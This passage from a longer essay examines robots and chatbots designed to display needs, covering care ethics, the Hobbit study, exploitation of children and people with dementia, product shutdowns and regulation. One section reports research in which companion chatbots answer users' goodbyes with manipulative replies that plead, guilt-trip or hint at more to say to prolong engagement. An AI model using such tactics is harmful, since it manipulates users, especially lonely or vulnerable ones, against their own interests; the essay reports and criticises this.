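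When Babyloid shows distress, it displays a need it does not have. The bin does need help to do its job, because it has no arms and the litter will stay on the floor unless someone picks it up. A child who drops a crisp packet into it does something useful for the people who use the room, though not for the bin itself.

esanum's *Robotics in elderly care* describes a German project, ReThiCare, that took a similar approach. The researchers spent a lot of time watching daily life in nursing homes and concluded that residents needed something that relieved boredom, got them moving and let them give as well as take. They came up with Sanne, a mobile robot that needs people's help.

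The Hobbit robot comes from a European project to help older people stay in their own homes. It watches for falls, picks things up off the floor and fetches them. *The Mutual Care Robot*, from the HOBBIT project, describes the aim as a relationship in which person and robot take care of each other, and compares it to building a bond with a pet.

*Mutual Care*, by Lammer, Huber and colleagues, suggests that an older person might be more comfortable with a robot's help if the robot sometimes needed hers. It gives two reasons. Members of self-help groups who both give and receive help think better of the group than members who only receive it. People also feel obliged to repay favours, so they find help harder to accept when they can't give anything back.

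To test this, they invited 49 people aged 70 or over, in Austria, Sweden and Greece, to do six tasks with Hobbit. The important one was the fourth, in which the participant asked Hobbit to fetch an object and the robot came back without it. Hobbit then asked 25 of the participants for help. They told it where to look, and it fetched the object, thanked them and offered some entertainment in return. With the other 24, it only reported that it had failed. The researchers had planned the failure, and a technician steered the robot by remote control, although it recognised and grasped objects by itself.

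After each task, the researchers asked who had supported whom. On the fourth task, significantly more of the group that had helped Hobbit said that they and the robot had supported each other. That group also found Hobbit easier to use and thought there was less to learn. The reasons people gave for helping included "because the robot asked me" and "because I want the object".

Several results don't fit the theory well. On an early task in which Hobbit picked something up without help, the control group was much more likely to report mutual support, and Lammer and colleagues can't explain why. By the final task, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The group that had helped Hobbit even gave a better rating to the size of the lettering on its screen, which suggests they simply felt more positive about the robot.

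They had good reason to be, because when they helped, Hobbit brought them what they had asked for. For the control group, it returned without the object and did not try again. A robot that succeeds is likely to seem better than one that fails, whether or not the person helped it. In a fairer comparison, Hobbit would also have found the object for the control group, on its own at the second attempt.

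The study also didn't measure whether helping Hobbit made anyone feel more capable or less lonely. Lammer and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people would accept the robot. That is a reasonable question for engineers, but people can become more willing to accept a robot without benefiting more from it.

Trials in people's homes are more informative than a single two-and-a-half-hour laboratory session. Eighteen older people later had a Hobbit robot at home for three weeks each, and described it as happy and friendly but too wide. A review of literature up to July 2024 found 39 studies of social robots in real homes. All took place in high-income countries, and users had rarely helped design the robots. Moyle's large trial of PARO didn't measure whether residents felt that the robotic seal depended on them.

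### Whether anyone has to receive the care

Even if looking after a robot does cheer people up, it may not amount to care. The political theorist Joan Tronto is one of the main figures in care ethics, an approach to morality that starts from people's dependence on one another. She divides care into four phases:

1. Caring about: someone notices a need.
2. Taking care of: someone accepts responsibility for meeting it.
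3. Care-giving: someone does the work.
4. Care-receiving: whoever or whatever has received the care responds, and the response helps to show whether the need has been met.

The last phase exists because carers make mistakes. A nurse may think she has made a patient comfortable until he tells her his hip hurts more than before.

Suppose the widow has a Moflin. She notices that it is restless, decides to see to it and strokes it until it squeaks. Tronto's idea of care covers much of what people do for things, so the response to care doesn't have to come from a being with feelings. A gardener who waters a fern too much can tell from its yellow leaves. If the widow puts the Moflin in its charger and it starts moving again, she has evidence that she met its need for power. But the squeak shows only that she did something Casio's software responds to, not that she relieved any loneliness.

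The philosopher Nel Noddings requires more than Tronto does. She thinks caring is a relation between two parties that is incomplete until the one cared for receives the care and responds to it. The response needn't be gratitude; it is enough for a baby to stop crying and look up at his father. Such responses also encourage carers to continue, which may be why Moflin's squeak works so well on its owners. For Noddings, however, the squeak wouldn't complete the relation, because there is nobody in the Moflin to receive the stroking.

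Her standard seems too strict for some human cases. A nurse who turns an unconscious patient every few hours to prevent bedsores may never get a response, yet her care succeeds if his skin stays healthy. His being better off surely matters most, and a response is usually just the best evidence of it. The widow's stroking fails this easier standard too, since the Moflin is no better off afterwards, though the stroking could still be good for her.

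### Feeling useful and being useful

A retired tailor mends coats for a charity two days a week. The charity can't use the coats and throws them away, but the manager is fond of him and keeps this from him. He dies believing that he kept dozens of people warm.

Philosophers disagree about whether this made the tailor's life worse. Hedonists hold that how well a life goes depends only on how it feels from the inside, so he missed nothing. Others hold that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. On this view his life went worse, because he wanted to keep people warm and didn't, even though he never found out. Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If the list includes being of use to others, the tailor lacked something important.

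If the widow believes that her Moflin needs her, she is making the tailor's mistake. If she knows that it doesn't, she avoids that mistake, but the robot still doesn't need her. She has something pleasant to do, and perhaps a feeling that the robot depends on her, much as Boutchia felt guilty about a robot dog that she knew didn't mind. That may be well worth having. But it makes the robot more like a good hobby than a dog, and its makers shouldn't claim that it lets her be needed.

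In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) uses an objective list theory to criticise robots that look after people. He imagines a windowless nursing home run entirely by robots. Beds turn the residents, a machine like a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes them, and robot companions chat to them all day. The residents laugh a lot and seem happy, but nobody from outside has entered the building for five years.

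Sparrow concedes that residents might be happier in a home staffed by robots than in an understaffed one where the carers are tired and curt, but he still thinks the robot home is a dystopia. If happiness were all that mattered, he argues, a home could care for people well by strapping them to their beds and keeping them on morphine. Getting what you want isn't enough either, because some wants are trivial and people in miserable circumstances learn to want less.

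He thinks the residents lack two goods that only people can provide. One, which he calls recognition, is having relationships with people who acknowledge you as a particular person and a valued member of a community. The other is respect, which means other people give your aims the same weight as anyone else's. He thinks that even a resident with severe dementia is worse off without these, whether or not she notices.

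His residents receive care from robots, while the widow gives care to one, so the argument needs some adapting. Being needed is often a form of recognition. When a neighbour asks the widow to mind her baby for an hour, the neighbour is treating her as someone the street can rely on. Moflin can recognise the widow's voice but can't value her. A home could give her recognition by asking her to lay the tables for lunch, and the other residents would have reason to thank her.

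None of this shows that the Moflin makes her worse off. Sparrow himself calls happiness an important part of well-being. If she enjoys an hour with the robot, knows what it is and gives up nothing for it, she is better off on all three theories. The theories are more likely to conflict when the robot replaces something else, for example if the home stops asking her to lay the tables because she seems content with her Moflin. A hedonist would count that as a loss only if it made her less happy.

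She might prefer it that way, and Sparrow accepts that living as you choose is probably a good in itself. But he points out that people can choose only from what is available. If a society spends its money on robots instead of carers' wages, older people may have to choose between a robot and nothing. Most will take the robot and say they are satisfied, but this won't show that it was the best anyone could have offered them.

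### What the robot's needs might cost other people

In 2006 Kahn and his colleagues proposed six benchmarks for robots that behave like people. One was reciprocity, the give and take of favours and consideration. A robot can meet this benchmark without being able to reciprocate, as long as people experience the relationship as reciprocal. The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe asks what would happen if engineers built such a robot.

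She starts from care ethics, in which reciprocity matters on two levels. Between individuals, it means looking after those who look after you, which gives some power back to people who would otherwise only receive help. Across a society, it means making sure that people who do caring work don't end up poorer for it. Tronto regards this second form of reciprocity as a political ideal. Everyone needs care at some point, so everyone owes something to those who provide it.

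Van Wynsberghe argues that robots can't take part in any of this. They need charging and software updates. A robot carrying out a command can seem to be doing its owner a favour, and the owner may then feel that she owes it one. Some Roomba owners want to do something nice for their vacuum cleaners and give them a day off from cleaning. Van Wynsberghe concludes that a robot can meet the benchmark only by deceiving people into thinking that it can reciprocate or that it deserves reciprocity.

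Her claim that robots neither reciprocate nor deserve reciprocity is conceptual, so no experiment with users could refute it. If returning a favour means doing good to whoever did the favour, nobody can return a favour to a Roomba, because nothing is good for it in the relevant sense. Anyone who agrees that today's robots feel nothing should probably accept this.

It doesn't follow that a robot must deceive people to seem reciprocal. An owner can give her Roomba the day off as a joke or a game without believing it is tired. Van Wynsberghe takes the Hobbit study to show that participants believed the robot was capable of reciprocal interactions. But Lammer and colleagues only asked participants who had supported whom. The participants had told Hobbit where to look and Hobbit had fetched the object, so "supported each other" was a fair description of what happened. They could have chosen it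 without thinking that Hobbit wanted anything or was grateful.

The roboticist Maartje de Graaf thinks critics make too much of deception in general. She says that people play roles with one another most of the time, and that in social life it is hard to tell what is real from what only appears real. She sees no problem if users feel that a robot serves them well and are satisfied with how it behaves. Van Wynsberghe replies that people's habit of deceiving one another doesn't make it acceptable to build deception into machines.

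That is a good reply to the point about role-playing, though a waiter's professional smile seldom deceives anyone, and a robot's squeak may be just as harmless. De Graaf's appeal to satisfaction is harder to accept, because the residents of Sparrow's windowless nursing home are satisfied too, and it would be strange to conclude that nothing was wrong there. Her standard does at least count against a robot whose demands make its owner anxious.

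Van Wynsberghe also predicts that robots in care will draw money away from hiring and training people. She fears that those who feel they owe something to a robot will be less willing to give anything back to human carers. Hospital staff might decide that a delivery robot deserves a rest and do its rounds themselves, even though the hospital bought it to save them work.

Sparrow gives better reasons for expecting spending to shift from human carers to robots. A person could meet any need that a robot can meet in aged care. Care companies are under pressure to cut costs, and charities and public providers have to compete with them. People often defend spending on these robots by pointing out that there will soon be too few workers to look after the old, but robots can solve that problem only if they do work that people would otherwise do. He therefore thinks it naive to expect care homes to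 spend the savings on more human company.

This is more convincing about robots that lift and wash people than about robots that ask for care. A Moflin can't do a nurse's job, and it might add to the staff's work, because someone has to charge it and find it when it goes missing. The likelier danger is that a manager who sees residents busy with robots will decide the residents no longer need an activities organiser or a volunteer who visits with a dog.

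There is much less reason to believe the prediction about goodwill. Gratitude isn't obviously limited the way a budget is, and someone who thanks her Roomba may also be the sort of person who thanks the cleaner. Van Wynsberghe offers the Roomba owners as evidence that robots can elicit consideration, but gives no evidence from them that anyone else received less of it. Researchers could test the prediction by asking care workers, before and after the robots arrive, how residents and their families treat staff.

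She also doubts the more hopeful prediction that people who learn give and take from a robot will be better at it with one another. Unlike people, robots obey, so the lessons may not carry over. She admits this is an empirical question, but thinks the research needed to settle it would cost too much to be justified. That seems hasty, because testing her own fears would require similar research.

She proposes that engineers design robots to support reciprocity between people. One of her examples is a powered suit that takes the strain when a nurse lifts a patient. The patient can't do much to spare the nurse's back, but a society that pays for the suit gives the nurse something back.

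A robot could also ask its owner to help something other than itself. Lammer and colleagues imagine one that tells its owner her flowers look thirsty, apologises that it can't handle water safely, and offers to show her which ones need it most. The robot gains nothing from this, but the flowers would wilt if she didn't water them.

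## Needs designed by a manufacturer

An early version of the Fitbit, a wearable activity tracker, displayed a flower that grew as its wearer took more steps. The flower needed nothing, but people's urge to nurture it got them walking, which was why they had bought the device. Kate Darling describes it in *on what emotional attachment to robots might mean for the future*, a Literary Hub extract from her 2021 book, and asks what else a company could get people to do this way and whether it would always be in those people's interest.

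A robot pet that seems lonely gets its owner to pick it up. Jonathan Gratch, who studies how people interact with virtual humans, says in WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; 'simulated love is never love'* that once people feel something has emotion, it merits protection from harm. An owner who comforts her robot every day is less likely to return it, and if the maker charges a monthly fee, her attachment keeps her paying. A maker could also have the robot ask for things that cost money. In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015), the law professor Woodrow Hartzog imagines a family's robot vacuum cleaner, Rocco, looking up with big, sad eyes and asking for a software upgrade.

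People also spend heavily on real pets, and not only because the pets need it. Darling puts American spending on pet food and treats at nearly $37 billion in 2019, and thinks marketing aimed at owners' emotions accounts for some of the growth. But vets and pet food companies don't decide what a dog's body needs, whereas a robot's maker decides both what the robot will ask for and what it will need to work.

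Sony's current robot dog, aibo, does some of its computing on the company's servers, so its owner needs a subscription. When Darling was writing, aibo cost $2,899.99, the first three years of the subscription were free, and Sony hadn't announced the price after that. She wondered whether Sony would base that price on the cost of the servers or on how much a household would pay to keep its companion "alive", and noted that Victorian thieves made good money by holding people's dogs to ransom.

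### Scheutz on one-sided bonds

In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, the robotics researcher Matthias Scheutz argues that one-sided attachments to robots leave people open to exploitation. Human emotions evolved for dealing with others who have emotions too. Empathy or guilt may stop a friend from talking you into a bad purchase, but a robot can evoke these feelings in its owner without having any of its own to restrain it. Scheutz imagines a hacker who takes control of a personal robot and uses the owner's affection for it to sell her things.

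The hacker can feel guilty, however, and so can the employees of a company that does the same thing. The robot makes exploitation easier mainly by keeping them away from the person they exploit. A salesman who visited a lonely widow every week might grow fond of her and stop pressing her to buy, but a company could use robots to press ten thousand widows at once without any of its staff having to meet them.

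Scheutz suggests protecting customers by giving complex robots mechanisms that could form the basis for feelings about themselves and others. If this worked, the robots could suffer, and companies would be selling moral patients to lonely people. It might also fail to protect customers, because a robot with feelings could feel guilty about the wrong things. Scheutz also fears that social robots could destroy human societies by exploiting people's emotions, but a hacked shopping recommendation would do far less harm than that. His narrower point, that one-sided affection gives somebody else power over the owner, doesn't depend on this fear.

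### Engaging toys and manipulative ones

*The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* (Donath, 2018) calls Sony's original AIBO an "innocent" robot. It gave an illusion of sentience, but the researchers who invented it wanted to make something likeable. They didn't design it to extract secrets or to persuade its owner to do anything except care for it and play with it. Donath contrasts it with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which helps people buy things from Amazon and "has customers" where AIBO had an owner.

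Even a toy that isn't manipulative can demand a lot of attention. Donath imagines a child at a family gathering ignoring his grandmother to look after a Tamagotchi. One parent might tell him to put it away because his grandmother is real and the Tamagotchi isn't. Another might be pleased that he is learning to be responsible. Both have a point, but neither has much reason to accuse Bandai, the toy's maker, of manipulating the boy, since the company earned nothing from the time he spent looking after it.

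A robot dog's whimper is useful to the child who owns it if it means that the battery is low. But if the dog whimpers whenever she reaches for the off switch, or droops until her parents buy more virtual treats, the manufacturer has timed the signs of distress for moments when the family's decision could cost the company money. The signs then push the family to change their minds for the sake of a robot that isn't suffering.

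One test of a toy's signal is whether the maker would be willing to print the reason for it on the box. Whimpering when the battery is low would be a selling point, but most parents would be put off by a toy that whimpers at bedtime to keep their daughter playing. A toy can pass this test and still be a nuisance, as the Tamagotchi was.

### Chatbots that don't want you to go

Some companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners, already display need when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first searched three collections of chatbot conversations for farewells such as "goodbye" and "gtg", and found them in between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations. Longer conversations were more likely to include one. An app can therefore often tell that someone is about to leave.

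The researchers then used a language model to simulate users saying goodbye 200 times to each of six apps. Each time, the model exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies. In five of the apps, they judged an average of 37.4 per cent of replies manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' well-being, produced no manipulative replies.

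Flourish shows that a companion chatbot doesn't have to behave like this, but it doesn't show that the other companies planned the behavior. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters picked at random, and a chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend may plead because such a character would. Still, a company that earns more when people stay longer has little reason to prevent this.

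To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for fifteen minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of those manipulative replies or a neutral one and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

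| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
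| Says it exists only for the user and needs her | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. When Jessie hinted at having something more to say, the number of messages rose fourteenfold and time spent rose about sixfold. The researchers describe the increase as up to fourteenfold, but that figure applies only to messages in this group. The openly needy reply had the smallest effect of the five, and guilt didn't explain any reply's effect.

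Many of those who stayed were trying to leave politely. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. When Jessie pleaded, one participant assured it that it had been "more than enough". Others were less gentle, and one cheerfully remarked that Jessie was about to stop existing.

These people had known Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for two years might feel much guiltier. De Freitas and colleagues also point out that guilt usually arises in close relationships, so their experiment was poorly suited to detecting it.

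The ratings in the last column suggest that customers may punish a company for a clingy chatbot. They are much less likely to punish it for one that arouses their curiosity, although that tactic kept people longest. Market pressure alone might therefore get rid of the pleading and leave the more effective tactic in place.

### From chatbots to robot pets

A Moflin can't hint that it has something to tell you, so it can't use the most effective of these tactics. It could whimper when its owner puts it down, which would be more like Jessie's plea. That plea had a modest effect on strangers, but a whimper might have a stronger effect on an owner who has stroked the robot every evening for a year.

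A robot pet also remains physically present, unlike a chatbot, which disappears when the user closes the app. Bryson (2010) observes that a machine with a physical effect on the world gives people a stronger sense of presence, because human perception evolved to assess social actions and reward them automatically. However, owners seldom announce that they are leaving, so a robot designed to whimper when they leave would have to detect cues such as putting on a coat.

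How a company earns its money matters as much as the machine's body. Most of the apps in the study make money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, all of which bring in more when people stay longer. Casio's revenue from Moflin comes mostly from selling the robot, so it gains little when an owner strokes it for an extra ten minutes. Ichikawa thinks a robot that simply sought attention would be tiresome, which fits the finding that neediness puts people off.

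This could change if advertising made robots cheaper. Donath thinks companion robots will probably become an advertising medium, as newspapers did. In 1836 the French paper *La Presse* found that it could cut its price and gain readers by selling advertisements. A robot could advertise gradually, by first making its owner want to please it and then telling her what it likes.

The findings on chatbots apply most directly to robots that hold conversations. They are a reason to suspect a similar effect with robots that only squeak, but they don't show how large it would be. Researchers could measure it by asking owners to switch off their robots at a set time each evening, having half the robots whimper at that moment, and recording how long the owners took.

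### Children

Healthy adults can usually remind themselves that a robot's distress is a performance. Young children may not know this, and telling them may not help. Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, describe a study by Turkle and her colleagues in which sixty children aged five to thirteen met two robots, Cog and Kismet. The children thought the robots could be their friends, and still seemed to think so after the researchers spent time showing them the machinery.

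In another of Turkle's studies, a ten-year-old called Melanie took the robotic doll My Real Baby home for several weeks. She said the doll hadn't known her at first, but now "she really knows me". Even toddlers may form bonds with a robot. When researchers put Sony's humanoid robot QRIO in a day-care centre for five months, children under two touched it more than they touched or hugged a teddy bear.

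The Sharkeys worry about robots that look after children for long periods, not about robots as toys. An infant needs a carer who can tell whether she is crying because she has dropped a toy or because her parents are fighting, and who responds accordingly. The Sharkeys think robots won't be able to do this for the foreseeable future, and that a child who spent most of her time with one might love something that couldn't love her back and grow up with serious difficulty forming attachments. They admit that nobody has shown this. Since the experiment would be too risky, they want the makers of robot nannies to prove that the robots benefit children, instead of waiting for critics to prove harm.

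That burden of proof seems right for a robot nanny, but it would be excessive for a toy. The Sharkeys' evidence of severe harm comes from Romanian orphanages, where children had hardly any human care. A girl who plays with a Furby for an hour before her father reads her a story isn't deprived of that care. Donath adds that compassion isn't a limited supply that a child uses up on a toy, and that it may grow with practice.

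A company can use a child's sense of responsibility for a toy that asks for care to get money from her parents. If a robot dog stays miserable until someone buys it a treat, a six-year-old may believe that her mother is letting it suffer. Her mother then has to buy the treat or seem cruel. Darling calls this sort of exploitation of inexperienced children clearly harmful, and that is hard to dispute. The company could instead let the child make a pretend treat for free, as Tiger Electronics did with Furby's food.

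A child also confides in a toy that seems to need her. The Sharkeys ask who may listen if the robot is recording, and whether the child will have the right to destroy the recordings when she is older. They propose that a robot show a clear signal, such as a flashing light, whenever it records. A four-year-old won't understand the light, so her parents need to know what it means.

### People with dementia

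A child gradually learns what a robot is, but a woman with dementia may have known last year and since forgotten. If her robot cat cries at six every evening, she may never get used to it, because each time may seem like the first. She also can't easily protect herself against a robot that asks for money, since she may not remember that she paid yesterday.

The Sharkeys are mainly afraid that robots will replace visitors. They cite a 2008 report by the charity Help the Aged, according to which 17 per cent of older people in Britain had contact with family, friends and neighbours less than once a week, and 11 per cent less than once a month. For some of them, a paid carer is the only company all day. A home that bought robots to reduce visits would take that company away.

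They are more hopeful about robot pets that supplement human company, because a pet gives residents and visitors something to talk about. As Kiesler did with the AIBO visits, they ask for fairer comparisons, such as with a foot massage or a sympathetic listener. They also suggest that looking after a robot could give older people a sense of control and even lengthen their lives. However, the claim about lifespan rests on Langer and Rodin's plant study, which no longer supports it.

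Critics of the Sharkeys can say that a lonely person often has no sympathetic listener to choose instead of a robot. One of the publications that Leineweber and colleagues reviewed argues that during a pandemic the alternative to a robot is often isolation. That is true in an emergency, but a care home's staff shortage is not an emergency if it happens every year. Leineweber and colleagues also found writers who suspect that robots meet emotional needs only superficially, and note that a person who depends less on other people may come to depend on a machine that breaks down.

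In a care home, the manager usually buys the robot, and he wants calm residents. This arrangement protects residents from robots that ask them for payment, but it may encourage makers to sell robots that keep residents occupied without checking whether they enjoy it. A woman who spends the afternoon trying to soothe a robot that acts distressed looks busy from the doorway, but staff would have to sit with her for a while to find out whether she was enjoying herself or was very worried.

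### When the company stops

Sony ended the original AIBO line in 2006, when new management was cutting costs, but kept supplying parts until 2014. Donath describes how owners then took their robot dogs to private repairers. One of them, a former Sony engineer named Hiroshi Funabashi, said that "repair" wasn't the right word for owners who thought of the robot as family. When new parts ran out, he and others paid their respects to AIBOs that were beyond saving before taking parts from them. In 2015 a priest at the 450-year-old Kofuku-ji temple in Chiba held a funeral for nineteen of these donor AIBOs, each tagged with its home town and its family's name.

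Many Western readers found the funeral absurd. Donath compares it with *kuyō*, Japanese farewell rites for useful objects. Seamstresses thank their broken needles and musicians thank their instrument strings, without having to believe that these objects can feel. Unlike needles, though, AIBO was designed to seem conscious. Sony's engineers even programmed it to pause before some responses, as if it were thinking.

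People can grieve for machines that display no needs at all. According to Engadget's *Who needs friends when robots are this sociable?* (2017), the researcher Julie Carpenter interviewed 22 soldiers who worked with military robots, and they reported feelings ranging from frustration and anger to sadness when the robots were destroyed. So a manufacturer isn't responsible for all such grief, but it is responsible for some of it if it designed the machine to win affection and advertised it on that basis. Sony sold AIBO as a true companion with real emotions, so it could hardly treat an owner's loss as merely the loss of an appliance.

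Embodied, an American company, closed more abruptly. It made Moxie, a talking robot for young children that cost about $800. In December 2024 it announced that it was shutting down because an expected investment had fallen through. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold conversations, so even a robot in perfect condition was going to stop talking, and parents had to explain this to children who thought of it as a friend. Embodied later released software that let owners with some technical skill run Moxie from a computer at home.

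A good engineer with spare parts could keep an old AIBO working after Sony lost interest in it, because its software ran on the robot itself. Moxie relied on a distant server, so its owners couldn't do the same until the company gave them the software. People who buy a robot like Moxie usually don't consider that whether their companion keeps working depends on a company's finances.

Nobody wronged the AIBOs or the Moxies, since they felt nothing, but their owners could be wronged. A company that invites people to grow attached to its product for years, and profits when they do, takes on more responsibility than one that sells umbrellas. It doesn't have to keep every robot running forever, but it should act like a retiring vet, who warns clients and passes on their animals' records. It should say before the sale how long it will provide support, give plenty of notice before ending it, and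 hand over whatever other people need to keep the robots running.

### Which rules apply

In 2010 a group of British researchers drew up five principles for robotics at a meeting organised by two public funding bodies, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Under one principle, designers shouldn't make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. In their commentary, the researchers accept that robot pets can give comfort, but warn that once an owner is attached, a manufacturer could claim that the robot has needs that unfairly cost her money. The drooping robot dog is exactly this kind of case, but the principles aren't law.

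Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that distort people's behaviour through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It isn't limited to chatbots, so it probably covers a robot pet with learning software, though probably not a 1996 Tamagotchi. Both prohibitions apply only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A robot's whimper might meet that test if it led a man with dementia to spend his savings, but would hardly do so if it kept a child up for ten minutes.

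In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against any "unfair and deceptive" trade practices. According to Jotwell's review of his article, Hartzog thinks this makes the agency well placed to deal with robots, including a dying Roomba that pleads for an upgrade. The power is broad enough to cover a Moflin. But the agency must choose to bring a case, and a company may not know in advance which practices are prohibited.

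California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. The law defines a companion chatbot as a system with a natural-language interface, so it could apply to a toy that chats but not to one that only squeaks. A California bill introduced the same month sought a multi-year halt to sales of toys containing companion chatbots.

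China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect in July 2026. They are aimed at systems that behave like people, so a furry robot that imitates a guinea pig isn't an obvious target.

Legislators have good reason to start with machines that talk, because a chatbot's words can do much more harm than a robot seal's squeaks. But a law requiring machines to disclose that they aren't human doesn't help the seal's owner, who never thought it was human but may wrongly believe that it is unhappy.

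### Disclosure, distress and support

Makers of social robots tell customers very different things. Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) found in *Promises, Promises* that robots vary widely in how and how far they communicate their intelligent features and supposed benefits. A standard statement that the robot has no feelings would at least stop companies from advertising emotions on one page and denying them on another. It would do little to help a child like Melanie or someone who will soon forget it.

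Telling people what a signal is for may work better than telling them that the robot is a machine. According to the HBS AI Institute, De Freitas's experiments show that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive a manipulative intention behind a chatbot's farewell. A label might therefore list what makes the robot whimper, anything it asks for that costs money, and what happens if the subscription lapses. Parents and care homes could use this information even when the person holding the robot couldn't.

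Limits on displayed distress would protect people who can't use a label. A robot's distress could fade by itself after a few minutes, as Moflin's moods do. The robot could go to sleep peacefully when somebody switched it off, and cheering it up should never require payment. Robots for people with dementia shouldn't cry at all. Such limits would make some toys duller, and a general ban on distress would have ruled out the Tamagotchi, whose fans liked having something to lose. For older children and adults who know it's a game, it should be enough that they can stop at any time without penalty.

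Guaranteed support is the most expensive of these measures, and the firms most likely to fail are the least able to pay for it. A promise of ten years' service is worthless if the company goes bankrupt in the second year. A better rule would require that the robot's basic behaviour work without a server and that the maker deposit its software with a third party, who would release it if the company closed. This would raise the price somewhat and might put off a few start-ups, but a child's robot wouldn't stop talking because its maker had lost an investor.
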